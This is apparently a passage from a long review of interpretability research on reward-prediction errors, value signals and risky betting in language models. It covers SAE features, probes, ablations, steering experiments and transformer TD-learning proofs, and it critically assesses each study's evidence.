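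The team compared three accounts of these choices by their negative log-likelihood, which is lower when an account gives higher probabilities to the choices the player made. Q-learning scored 2,729, and a version with a discount factor of zero, which ignores future reward, scored 2,864. A rule that repeats frequent choices scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

The gap of 135 between the first two is strong evidence that Llama took future reward into account. But it is spread over several thousand choices, so it adds only one or two percentage points to the probability of a typical choice. Nearly all of the gain must come from the first choice in each episode, because that choice never brings a reward itself and a learner that ignores the future has no reason to prefer either side.

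Other strategies besides Q-learning also look ahead. Each choice always led to the same place and each ending always gave the same reward, so a player could search the prompt for the episode with the highest reward and copy it. In the human version, the first choice usually, but not always, leads where the player expects, which makes planning easier to detect.

The team looked for the prediction error by recording the residual stream just before each choice and training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each of the 80 layers. The recordings included games in which the payoffs or the routes changed halfway. Route changes are especially useful because they produce an error without a payment, which a feature that only copied the latest payment would not reflect. Suppose the best ending is worth 9 points after the apple and 6 after the orange, and the player has learned that left leads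 to the apple. With γ at 0.99, left is worth 0.99 × 9 = 8.91. If left then leads to the orange, the error is 0 + (0.99 × 6) − 8.91 = −2.97.

The best match was a feature in layer 34, whose correlation with the TD error was 0.58, so the error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. In the games the team plotted, the feature jumped when the routes or payoffs changed, much as the TD error did.

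The team reported the best feature from all 80 layers, and it averaged the TD error over the last four moves partly because that setting matched the activations well. Both choices made a high correlation more likely, but neither would probably produce a correlation of 0.58 by itself unless the feature and the error share a simpler pattern, such as a slow drift over the game.

The team then switched the feature off by replacing the activations in layer 34, before each choice, with the SAE's reconstruction without that feature. Llama earned significantly less, and its choices looked less like those of a Q-learner. Removing the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make the choices less like Q-learning, so the SAE's imperfect reconstruction did not cause this change. However, the least correlated feature may hardly vary, in which case removing it would do nothing. A stronger control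 would remove a feature that is just as active but unrelated to the error.

Clamping the feature at −10 weakened the match between later features and both Q-values and TD errors. We would expect this if the network used the error to update its values, but a large enough disturbance might have the same effect whatever the feature represents.

### Prediction errors without choices or rewards

In a second experiment, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid, where reaching the goal earned a point and every other move lost a point. Instead of playing, Llama predicted an agent's next move from the record of that agent's earlier moves. Its predictions were better with the true rewards in the prompt than with random ones, so it was not merely continuing a familiar sequence of moves. Deleting the rewards made little difference while the agents were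 exploring, but made Llama's predictions worse later on.

Features matched the agent's TD error more closely in this game. The team chose four, from four layers in the second half of the network, each with a correlation of at least 0.75. Switching them off clearly reduced the accuracy of Llama's predictions, while switching off the least correlated features in the same layers hardly changed it.

Centaur's failed reversals showed that predicting a learner's moves is a different skill from learning. The features in the grid experiment track the errors of an agent that Llama observes, and they may have no role in Llama's own choices. The team trained each SAE on a single task, so features from one game cannot be matched directly to features from another.

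A third experiment had no rewards at all. The team took 15 words and linked each to four others, forming three clusters of five. Llama read a random walk of 401 words along these links and predicted each next word. TD learning can handle this task if it counts visits instead of rewards. For each word, the learner stores a row M of expected future visits to every word, with later visits counting for less. This table is called the successor representation, and its error is

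δ = visit to the current word + γM(next word) − M(current word).

SAE features had a correlation of 0.60 with this error, but only 0.18 with a simpler signal, the surprise of a learner that just counts which word follows which. When the team switched off the best-matching feature, in layer 64, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest possible accuracy was 25%, because each word had four equally likely successors.

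This result makes it more plausible that Llama uses something like TD learning, but less clear that the feature in the two-step task concerns reward. The feature may be part of a more general mechanism for predicting upcoming text, much as some theorists now link dopamine to more than reward.

Demircan and colleagues did not establish which parts of the network compute the prediction error or whether other language models have similar features. Later researchers have studied both questions, mostly with different tasks and tools.

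### Value as the chance of a correct answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signals of value inside models as they solved problems, mostly in mathematics. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the value of a half-written answer is the chance that the model will finish it correctly. They report finding "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", using "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer.

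Their value probe is a small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units that predicts a value from the activations at one layer of the language model. The team trained it by TD learning, which moves the prediction at each token towards the prediction at the next token, and the last prediction towards the actual outcome. Because the team applied the TD rule to the probe, the probe's success does not show that the language model itself learns this way.

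The team then ranked the coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on them, removed the lowest-ranked ones, and checked how well the rest still predicted success. They took the reading at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC stayed roughly level even when less than 1% of the coordinates remained. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model used as the main example, 1% is about 50 of the 5,120 coordinates.

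The probe's predictions were only modestly accurate. Its AUC averaged 0.67 across four smaller models and two benchmarks, even with the best-performing amount of pruning in each case. Question length alone scored 0.62, and on the smallest model it beat the probe on both benchmarks. A few dozen coordinates are evidently enough for predictions of this quality, but the other coordinates may hold the same information. If the information is spread widely, almost any small sample of coordinates would be enough. Training a probe on a random 1% of them would help test this.

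The AUC was mostly above 0.8 by the end of the answer. The signal is stronger there because the model can use its own earlier reasoning.

### Removing the value coordinates

Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value coordinates to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning. The model normally solves 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy after each ablation.

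| Coordinates set to zero (1%) | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked by the value probe | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Top-ranked by a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Largest weights in the MLP's output | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| Top-ranked by Wanda, which combines weights and activations | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

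Removing the value coordinates clearly hurts the model's performance, far more than removing a random set does. It is less clear that the loss of value information causes the damage. A model that had lost only its estimate of success should still be able to solve easy problems, but removing 1% of the coordinates in layer 5 left it solving almost none.

Zeroing a coordinate can remove more than the signal being studied, just as the suction lesions in monkeys also cut fibres connecting other regions. Later layers of a transformer read everything from the residual stream, so zeroing a coordinate deletes whatever earlier layers wrote there, for any purpose. Zero may also be far from the coordinate's usual value. Setting each coordinate to its average would be a gentler test, because it would remove the variation without pushing the network into an unusual state.

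Xu and colleagues repeated the layer 2 ablation on other tasks to check whether the damage was specific. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on the science questions in ARC. It changed little on two tests of factual recall, from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

The team takes this as a sign that the coordinates are specific to reward. But a correct answer earns the same reward in a recall test as in a mathematics test, so it isn't clear why a reward signal should matter only for mathematics. The difference may instead come from answer length. A recalled fact takes a few words, while a solution can run to hundreds, so a slight disturbance at every token has more chances to derail the solution. Testing recall questions with long answers, or mathematics questions with very short ones, would distinguish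 the two explanations.

Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might not select the same coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with those that have unusually large values, which networks can depend on heavily whatever they represent. The team tested four ways of picking out exceptional coordinates or weights in layer 2. The most damaging lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value coordinates. This makes size a less likely explanation, but the team still lists it as unresolved. Their conclusion that the interventions "confirm" a specific tie to reward is therefore too strong given these caveats.

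The team also compared the top 1% of coordinates in the original Qwen model with the top 1% in two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. I calculate from the reported overlap that roughly 44% were the same, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Whatever these coordinates represent was therefore partly in place before the model received any training on reward.

### Coordinates that follow unexpected progress

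For the "dopamine neurons", Xu and colleagues needed a prediction error for each step of an answer. They split the answer into paragraphs, had the model complete it several times from the end of each paragraph, and used the share of correct completions as the value at that point. The error for a paragraph is the change in this share from its start to its end. If half of the completions from the start of a paragraph are correct and 90% of those from its end are, the error is about +0.4.

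A second probe learned to predict this error from the average activations over the paragraph. The team trained and tested it only on paragraphs where the chance of success changed by more than 0.3, yet the correlation averaged only 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. With a threshold of 0.1, the average was 0.15. These averages are a better guide than the team's examples to how closely the activations follow the error, because the examples are selected cases. The examples look more impressive, with one coordinate in layer 5 peaking when the model finds a key step and dipping when it makes a mistake.

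Even a weak signal can be useful. The team had models write four candidate paragraphs at a time and continue from the one the probe scored highest. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500 this way, compared with 66.1% when they continued from a random candidate and 67.3% when they used their own ratings of the candidates.

In the standard theory, dopamine both signals an error and changes the connections that produced the wrong expectation. This experiment doesn't show that the language model uses the signal to correct an expectation. The most relevant evidence is that zeroing the top 20% of value coordinates in earlier layers disrupted the layer 5 coordinate, while zeroing a random 20% had little effect. This suggests that the two kinds of coordinates are connected, but the damage was extensive. Xu and colleagues describe the names as analogies of computational role and claim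 no biological correspondence.

### Reward or confidence

When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the expected reward equals the probability of being right. Xu and colleagues' probes therefore cannot distinguish value from confidence, and the team itself uses the value coordinates to predict how likely a model is to succeed.

The Iowa task could separate a signal for value from a signal for the chance of winning. In the first ten cards, deck B gives a net gain on nine but loses an average of $25 a card. Deck C gives a net gain on only five and breaks even on the others, but gains an average of $25 a card. A signal for the chance of winning should be higher for deck B, and a signal for value should be higher for deck C. Experimenters could run a similar test on mathematics problems by stating that a correct answer earns 1 point or 10. Raising the stakes should increase the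 value signal but leave confidence about the same.

Until someone runs such a test, confidence is the simpler description of what Xu and colleagues found. Their rewards never varied in size, question length predicts success almost as well as the probe does, and many of the coordinates were already there before reinforcement learning. There is stronger evidence that the feature in Llama's two-step task represents reward, because the endings were worth different numbers of points and the prompt stated them. But Llama also has similar prediction-error signals during the random walk through words, which involves no rewards.

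### Single neurons and features

The two teams also disagree about where to look. Demircan and colleagues used SAEs because a single coordinate often mixes several concepts, and because testing all 8,192 coordinates in each of 80 layers would require a huge number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues expected a few coordinates to be enough. They argue that the chance of success is a single number, which takes little space to store, and that networks tend to represent frequently useful information separately.

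The first part of that argument is weaker than it seems. A single number needs only one direction in activation space, but that direction can be a weighted sum of thousands of coordinates and need not line up with just a few of them.

The word "neuron" can also mislead here, because interpretability researchers usually use it for a unit inside an MLP module. Each MLP unit applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which makes it a distinct part of the computation. The coordinates of the residual stream aren't distinct in this way, because later layers take weighted sums of them. In principle, one could rotate the whole vector, adjust the weights to match, and get the same output from different coordinates.

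Xu and colleagues therefore need to show that their coordinates are special. One test would be to rotate the activations at random, retrain the value probe, and prune it the same way. If 1% of the rotated coordinates predicted success just as well, the original coordinates would not be special.

### Networks trained on reward

Llama's weights stay fixed while it plays, so any learning during a game must happen in its activations. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) showed that a much smaller network can learn this way, and proposed that the prefrontal cortex does the same.

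Their network was recurrent, so it carried its internal state from one trial to the next. On each trial it received its last action and reward, then output a new action and an estimate of value. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on a long series of two-option games with different odds, then froze the weights and gave it new games. The network still tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such games.

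The network had learned a way of learning that suited the games it was trained on. When the two options' odds always added up to 1 in training, it found the better option faster than a network trained on unrelated odds, because each result then gave information about both options. In another set of games, the odds were stable for a while and then changed often. The network adjusted faster in the changeable periods, as people do, and 37% of its units tracked how changeable the game was. When the team suppressed the two units most closely tied to this quantity, the network learned more slowly.

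Individual units also encoded the last action, the last reward and the current value, as neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex do. The value signals are partly built in, because training required the network to output an estimate of value. A language model has no such output, so finding value signals inside one is more surprising.

In Wang and colleagues' theory, dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal network, and the activity of that network then handles fast learning within a task. Llama's layer 34 feature works within a single prompt, while the weights stay the same, so its nearest equivalent in the brain would be prefrontal activity rather than dopamine. The nearest equivalent to dopamine would be the text-prediction error that adjusted Llama's weights in training.

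### Proofs that transformers can run TD learning

Transformers are built differently from recurrent networks, and several teams have asked whether they can carry out TD learning. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that they can by specifying weights that do it. Their proof uses the softmax attention found in real language models, whereas earlier proofs relied on a simplified form.

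In their construction, the prompt lists a series of moves, each with a description of the situation and the reward that followed. Every layer then revises its estimate of the value of a situation s:

new v(s) = v(s) + sum over past moves of (weight × δ)

Each δ is the TD error of one past move under the current estimates. The attention weights add up to 1 and are largest for moves made in situations similar to s. One attention head applies these corrections, and a second carries the discounted value of each next situation back to the one before it, where the next layer uses it.

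Suppose the record shows a move from A to B with no reward, followed by a move from B that earned a reward of 1 and ended the game. All values start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each situation's value is updated using only its own past move. After the first layer, B has a value of 1 and A is still at 0. In the second layer, the error for A is 0 + (0.9 × 1) − 0 = 0.9, so A's value rises to 0.9. Each layer carries the reward's effect back one more step. An ordinary TD learner needs repeated experience to do this, but the transformer does it while reading the prompt once.

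The estimates approach the true values as layers are added, provided attention separates situations sharply enough. At γ = 0.9, the proof requires more than 95% of each situation's attention weight to fall on earlier visits to that situation. Xie and colleagues also prove that their weights are an optimal solution for one kind of training on reward tasks, which makes it more plausible that training could find them.

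Their transformer only estimates values. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show that a single layer with simplified attention can also compute the updates that improve a player's choices. It can carry out SARSA, for example, a relative of Q-learning that uses the action the player actually takes next instead of assuming the best one. They also prove that training leads to the right weights if it starts close enough to them. But they train the network on the correct SARSA update at every step, so it learns to copy a known algorithm and doesn't have to discover one.

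Llama did not have the tidy inputs or training objectives that these proofs assume. The proofs show that a transformer can do TD learning, but the evidence that Llama does something similar comes from the experiments. The theory also suggests a further experiment. If a model passes value back one step per layer, then in a game with many steps, a probe should detect the value of positions close to the reward in earlier layers and the value of more distant positions only in later layers.

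### Attention heads that track reward

A model has to find the rewards in the prompt before it can compute a prediction error. Attention heads, the separate units of an attention module, determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) looked for heads whose attention depends on reward.

One method asks a model to attempt a task repeatedly, with all its earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. On puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 solved 90% within 50 attempts, while picking the best of many independent attempts solved 49%. The scores mattered, because performance dropped when researchers set them all to zero.

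The team examined attention in a different model, Qwen3-32B, on a creative writing task in which each earlier attempt had a score of either 1 or 10. Of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, 597 (29%) attended significantly more to high-scoring attempts or significantly more to low-scoring ones. Chance would produce about 5%.

These heads could be responding to something other than the score. Better attempts also differ in their text, and if the model improves over time, they tend to come later in the prompt. A head that attends more to coherent or recent text would then appear to track reward. To rule this out, experimenters could swap the scores without changing the attempts. A head that responds to reward should shift its attention with the scores. They could then ablate those heads during a gambling task. If features like the one in layer 34 stopped following the TD error, this would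 identify part of the circuit that Demircan and colleagues left unexplained.

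## Slot-machine betting traced from behaviour to internal states

A slot-machine player decides only how much to bet and when to stop, whereas in the two-step task Llama could raise its score by learning which route gave the best rewards. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee and colleagues gave these slot-machine decisions to six language models. They looked for traces of the decisions in two models' activations, then edited the activations to see whether the bets would change. The latest of the paper's three versions, for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, makes much weaker claims about the activations than the first two.

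### Going broke on a slot machine

Each game starts with $100. A spin wins 30% of the time and pays three times the bet, so a $1 bet returns 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average. The average loss is 10% of the bet at any bet size, so a player who wants the most money on average should stop before the first spin. The prompt reports each result only as a win or a loss, so there are no near-misses.

In half of the games the model could bet exactly $10 or stop. In the other half it could bet any amount from $5 up to its whole balance. The prompt could also include any of five optional lines: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. Each model played 50 games for each of the 32 combinations of these lines with each bet type, for a total of 3,200 games.

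| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Rounds played, variable bets | Total staked, variable bets | Average loss, variable bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 5.5 | $128 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 7.6 | $82 | $7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 | $177 | $27 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 27.5 | $483 | $52 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 28.5 | $570 | $60 |
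| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 7.7 | $182 | $17 |

Most of this gap comes from the rules of the game. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and with fixed bets the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average. The amount lost also depends mostly on the amount bet. Five of the six models lost between 8% and 11% of what they bet, close to the expected 10%, and Gemini lost 15%.

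Bankruptcy also combines different kinds of play. Of Gemini's 769 bankrupt games with variable bets, 320 ended on a single large first bet, whereas LLaMA typically played for many rounds. Only LLaMA's pattern looks like a gambler who can't leave the machine. To describe the betting itself, the team used three indicators. Two of them are simple functions of the bet and the balance:

betting aggression = average of (bet ÷ balance)

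extreme betting = share of bets that are at least half of the balance

The third, loss chasing, measures how much the model raises its betting after a loss. A model that bets $20 with $80 left has an aggression of 0.25 for that round. This ratio can rise even when the bet stays the same, since $10 is 10% of $100 but 20% of $50, which complicates the team's later search for the indicators in the activations.

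### The freedom to change a bet

To make the comparison fairer, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum bet for both kinds of game. In the fixed games the model had to bet the maximum or stop, and in the variable games it could bet any amount up to that maximum. The table gives bankruptcy rates for fixed bets, then variable bets, over 50 games each, with all five extra lines in the prompt.

| Model | $10 maximum | $30 maximum | $50 maximum | $70 maximum |
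|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% → 2% | 0% → 20% | 4% → 26% | 0% → 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% → 12% | 2% → 40% | 30% → 56% | 2% → 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% → 16% | 12% → 66% | 66% → 84% | 20% → 62% |

Models with variable bets went bankrupt more often, even though they bet less per round. But with the basic prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either betting rule, so the effect depends heavily on the lines added to the prompt.

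The GPT models often declined to play at all when the fixed bet was large. GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36% of games at a fixed $70, but in every game when it could choose the amount. Gemini is the better test because it played every game at the $70 maximum under both rules. With fixed bets, it staked about $65 a round for 2.9 rounds and went bankrupt 20% of the time. With variable bets, it staked about $48 a round for 5.9 rounds and went bankrupt 62% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the larger total staked with variable bets, $282 a game compared with $188. Counting only bankruptcies within the first $200 staked narrowed the gap to 34% with variable bets and 18% with fixed bets.

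Variable betting gives a model several freedoms at once, and a further experiment on LLaMA separated them.

| Who sets the bet | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after a first loss | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

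LLaMA's bankruptcy rate barely changes when it can choose its bet size once, but rises from 5% to 85% when it can choose a new size each round. This is because it then always bets again after its first loss and continues for about 16 rounds. In a game with a negative expected return, a player who keeps betting eventually goes broke, even with modest bets.

This may resemble the illusion of control, where people overrate their chances because they make the choices themselves, but affordability could also explain part of it. After losing a fixed $70 bet, the player has $30 left and the next bet takes all of it, while a player who can revise the bet can drop to a few dollars and keep playing. Affordability can't explain everything, though. When LLaMA named its bet once, it chose about $37 on average, so a first loss usually left enough for another bet of the same size, yet it placed one only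 45% of the time. Letting the model only lower its bet, or only raise it, would help show which freedom it uses.

### Targets and the choice of odds

The second game, investment choice, separates risk preference from bet size. Each round the model picks a 10% chance of nine times its money, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, a 50% chance of 1.8 times, or a safe exit that returns the money and ends the game. All three gambles return 90 cents on the dollar on average, so choosing among them shows how much variance the model prefers. The maximum bet ranged from $10 to $70.

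The maximum bet mattered most in this game. With fixed bets, the average bankruptcy rate across the six models rose from 5.8% at $10 to 46.5% at $70. Letting the models choose their bets mostly made the games longer and did not sharply raise bankruptcy, so the slot-machine result doesn't fully carry over to this game, even though the average loss is the same.

The instruction to set a target had the next largest effect. It raised the bankruptcy rate from 19% to 36% on average, more than the instruction to maximise reward did. But nearly all of the rise came from the four closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect. The rate rose by 3.7 percentage points on LLaMA and by 0.3 on Gemma, where the change is indistinguishable from zero.

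A model that obeys such an instruction has to take risks. Suppose it decides to turn $100 into $200 and plays until it succeeds or goes broke. Every bet loses money on average, so its average final balance can't exceed $100, which means it can reach $200 at most half of the time. It will therefore go broke at least half of the time by following the instruction, even if it has no compulsion to gamble.

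Obedience is a weaker explanation for why models raise their target during play. On a strict count, the closed models raised it in 37% of games when told only to set a target, and in almost none without that instruction. Increases were still more common with the instruction when the team counted only those made after the balance had reached the old target, meaning the models had met their goal and kept playing.

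When the prompt included the optional lines giving the payout and the win rate, the models could also have worked out that the game was a losing one. Yet they went bankrupt no less often when both lines were present. But prompts with both lines also tended to be longer, and longer prompts were associated with more bankruptcy whatever they contained. Among prompts with the same number of optional lines, bankruptcy rates were 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the odds were stated.

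Telling the models that the odds gave the game a negative expected value, and that stopping immediately was best, worked better. With variable bets and a $70 maximum, adding this instruction cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to zero for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. The GPT models did not go bankrupt in this experiment even without it.

### Reading the bets from activations

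Only LLaMA and Gemma have accessible activations. These two models also played a third game, a mystery wheel with zones that pay two, three or eight times the bet, or nothing. Its average return is again 90 cents on the dollar, but the prompt describes the zones in words without giving their probabilities.

Lee and colleagues recorded the activations just before each decision, passed them through an SAE, and tried to predict the three indicators from the SAE's features. The prompt states the balance, which affects the ratio of bet to balance by simple arithmetic, so a naive probe might only recover the balance. The team therefore trained a separate predictor, a random forest, to estimate each indicator from the balance and round number alone. Subtracting this estimate leaves the part of the indicator that those two quantities don't explain.

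The probe for the remainder used the 200 features that correlated best with it. The team fitted the probe's weights by ridge regression, which discourages large weights, and tested it on games it had not seen. Its score, R², is the share of variation it explains, with zero meaning it does no better than guessing the average. The random forest also has to be fitted without the test games, because fitting it on all the games leaked information about the answers into the test. In the worst case, a yes-or-no version of loss chasing on the mystery wheel, the leak raised LLaMA's R² from 0.29 to 0.78.

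The table gives the results without the leak, all from layer 22. A dash marks a result within two standard errors of zero.

| Game | Indicator | Gemma R² | LLaMA R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | Betting aggression | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| Slot machine | Loss chasing | 0.059 | 0.106 |
| Slot machine | Extreme betting | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| Investment choice | Betting aggression | 0.203 | 0.268 |
| Investment choice | Extreme betting | – | 0.307 |
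| Mystery wheel | Betting aggression | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Mystery wheel | Loss chasing | 0.107 | 0.145 |

These signals are weak, since even the best explains less than a third of the variation. The highest values also come from the investment game, where the team counted decisions to quit as well as bets. About a third of LLaMA's decisions in that game were to quit, so the probe may partly detect that the model is about to do so.

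The signals are weak, but they aren't due to chance. Shuffling the labels removed them, other layers gave similar results, and probes for the yes-or-no version of loss chasing still worked on prompt combinations left out of their training. As expected, the slot-machine probes explained nothing when the game fixed the bet.

In the slot-machine task, Gemma's activations hold some information about the coming bet that is not in the game record in the prompt, though the SAE may miss much of it. A predictor given the record explained 14.0% of the variation, the SAE features explained 16.7%, and the two together explained 20.5%. Against a fuller record of 65 quantities, the raw activations still added about 6 percentage points. The SAE features added 4.4 points when the team kept all rounds of a game together in either training or testing, but only 0.2 when it kept similar game states together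 instead, below the 1.7-point margin it had set in advance.

The probe also predicted betting better when the prompt told the model to set a target. Among Gemma's slot-machine decisions with middling balances, the R² for aggression was 0.19 with that instruction and 0.04 without it. Lee and colleagues describe this as autonomy strengthening the signal. But the instruction also changes the bets themselves, and a probe has little variation to explain when the bets are nearly all alike.

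### A weak overlap between the games

The slot-machine features that best predicted loss chasing did worse than a random baseline on the mystery wheel, and the mystery-wheel features failed on the slot machine. If a model had a general signal for risky betting, a probe trained on one game should work on another. Gemma's probes for betting aggression shared 56% to 67% of their top 200 features across games, while LLaMA's shared only 6% to 14%. Shared features can still need different weights in each game, so overlap doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer.

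The team also looked for structure shared across games in the raw activations. For each game, it found the direction that best separated final decisions in games that ended in bankruptcy from those in games the model chose to leave. The directions from different games were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.03 and 0.04. The small subspace they span separated the two endings well in each game, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.97 on Gemma. This is expected, because the subspace includes the direction fitted to that game.

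A more informative test builds an axis from two games and tries it on the third. At one of Gemma's layers, this axis separated the third game's endings better than random directions did, whichever game the team left out. But bankrupt games end with little money, so the axis might only track the balance. When the team removed the balance from the activations at layer 22, Gemma's shared axis did worse than random directions in all three games. LLaMA's still did better than random directions, though in the investment game only by 0.655 to 0.649. The three games therefore share at most a faint common signal, and only in LLaMA.

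### Two directions, and only one moves the bet

The team then tested whether the signals affect the model's choice, using two directions in activation space. The first is the sum of the SAE features' vectors, each multiplied by its weight in the probe. To get the second without the probe, the team ranked rounds by bet size, adjusted for balance and round number, and subtracted the average activations of the bottom quarter from those of the top quarter. None of these rounds came from the games later used for testing.

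To steer the model, the team added a direction u at six neighbouring layers, layers 16 to 21 on Gemma:

new activations = old activations + dose × 3% of the typical activation length × u

The team ran 200 trials at each dose from −3 to +3, with the same game situations and random seeds so that only the edit differed. It also tested twenty random directions of the same length to measure how far the bets would move under any disturbance of that size. In a separate test, the team removed each direction from the activations. It used a third direction, which tracks the balance, as a further comparison.

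| Direction (Gemma, slot machine) | Change in bet ÷ balance per unit of dose | Distance from random directions, in standard deviations | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bet minus low-bet rounds | +0.046 | 4.4 | −0.037 |
| SAE probe | +0.008 | 0.8 | −0.003 |
| Balance | +0.007 | 0.7 | +0.046 |

Over the full range of doses, the high-minus-low direction raised the bet by about 28% of the balance. Removing it cut the average bet by more than half. The probe's direction had neither effect, although the probe could decode betting from these same layers. Tiwari and colleagues found the same gap between decodable and causal information for truth in Gemma.

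An experiment in the appendix suggests that the probe's direction doesn't fail because probes in general find information that the network doesn't use. The team trained a new probe on the same target, using raw activations instead of SAE features, and the direction from that probe did move the bet. Bets rose from 3% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 21% at +3, a slope of 0.033. The team ran no random directions for this test, but the table implies that the slopes of the original twenty random directions had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a slope of 0.033 would probably be well outside their range.

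Lee and colleagues therefore blame the fit to the sparse features for the failure to steer the bet. Their main contrast is narrower than it first sounds, because a plain probe worked for both reading and steering. The experiment shows that building a direction from 200 selected SAE features loses whatever changes the bet, but not that reading and steering rely on different signals.

Removing half of the high-minus-low component in Gemma lowered the average bet to 2.6% of the balance, while removing all of it lowered the bet to 2.8%. If the strength of this component set the size of the bet, removing half should have had a smaller effect than removing all of it.

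Evidence from LLaMA supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Removing the high-minus-low direction lowered its average bet from 21% to 16% of the balance. Adding the direction had an effect that stood out from those of five random directions only at the strongest dose. Strong doses also made models give answers with no readable bet, and the team accepted LLaMA's slot-machine results as long as half of the replies were readable. The readable replies may not be typical.

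Editing layer 22 alone had little or no effect, whichever method the team tried. Without edits, Gemma bet about 5% of its balance when the prompt didn't tell it to set a target and 22% when it did. Copying the layer's activations from the prompt with the instruction into the one without it raised the bet only to 7% or 8%. The instruction's effect therefore doesn't pass through that layer in a form that a single patch can transfer. The model might also recover the original prompt from earlier layers as it writes its answer.

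### Stake size or appetite for risk

A direction that raises bets might represent an appetite for risk, or merely a tendency to name larger amounts. Steering across games helps distinguish the two. The team built four directions in Gemma: one from slot-machine bets, one from risky choices in the investment game, one from decisions to spin the mystery wheel, and one from what these three had in common. It applied each direction to all three games, giving twelve combinations, and predicted the sign of every effect beforehand from the angles between directions.

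Two combinations involved directions nearly at right angles, so the team excluded them in advance as unreliable and required eight of the other ten to succeed. Only seven did, so the test failed by the team's standard, although among those ten, every combination that targeted the slot machine or the investment game came out as predicted.

All three failures were on the mystery wheel. The team argues that the spin rate had little room to rise there because Gemma already chose to spin 82% of the time. But in one of the two combinations set aside, the slot-machine direction raised the rate by 3.4 standard deviations relative to random directions. So there was evidently some room for an increase, but the direction built from the wheel itself failed to produce one. These distances are all rough estimates because each game had only three random directions.

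The slot-machine direction made Gemma bet more on the slot machine but choose risky options less often in the investment game, as expected from the angle between the two games' directions. Even the supposedly shared direction lowered slot-machine bets while increasing risky choices. A general appetite for risk should have increased both, so the slot-machine direction is better described as a direction for stake size. On this evidence, Gemma has no single direction that controls risk-taking.

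These games also can't show whether the model represents value. Every gamble loses 10% on average, so the expected return per dollar never varies, and researchers can't match a probe or direction to it. The Iowa task would allow that comparison because its decks differ in average return.

The prompt also changed how strongly steering worked. On Gemma, the same dose of the slot-machine direction had about 30% more effect with the instruction to set a target, and about 40% less with the instruction to maximise reward. LLaMA showed the opposite order, but the difference was no longer distinguishable from noise after the team excluded unreadable replies and the strongest dose. LLaMA's results also differed across games. Its slot-machine direction raised bets, but the directions from the other two games had the opposite of the intended effect in their own games.

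### What the first two versions claimed

The first version, from September 2025, gave a much simpler account. It compared LLaMA's SAE features in 211 games that ended in bankruptcy and 6,189 that ended with a voluntary stop, and found 3,365 features that differed between the two groups. The team then set individual features to their average value in one group or the other, and found 361 "safe" features that made LLaMA stop more often and 80 "risky" ones that kept it betting. From this, the first version concluded that specific features "directly control risk-taking behavior" and that AI systems had developed human-like addiction mechanisms.

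HackerNoon's summary of the second version of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* gives different counts, 23 safe features and 89 risky ones. In the first version, which examined only layers 25 to 31, safe features clustered in the last three layers. In the second, all the safe features were between layers 4 and 19, and risky features dominated the later layers. If the features were stable parts of a mechanism for controlling risk, the safe ones should not have disappeared from the final layers between two analyses of the same task.

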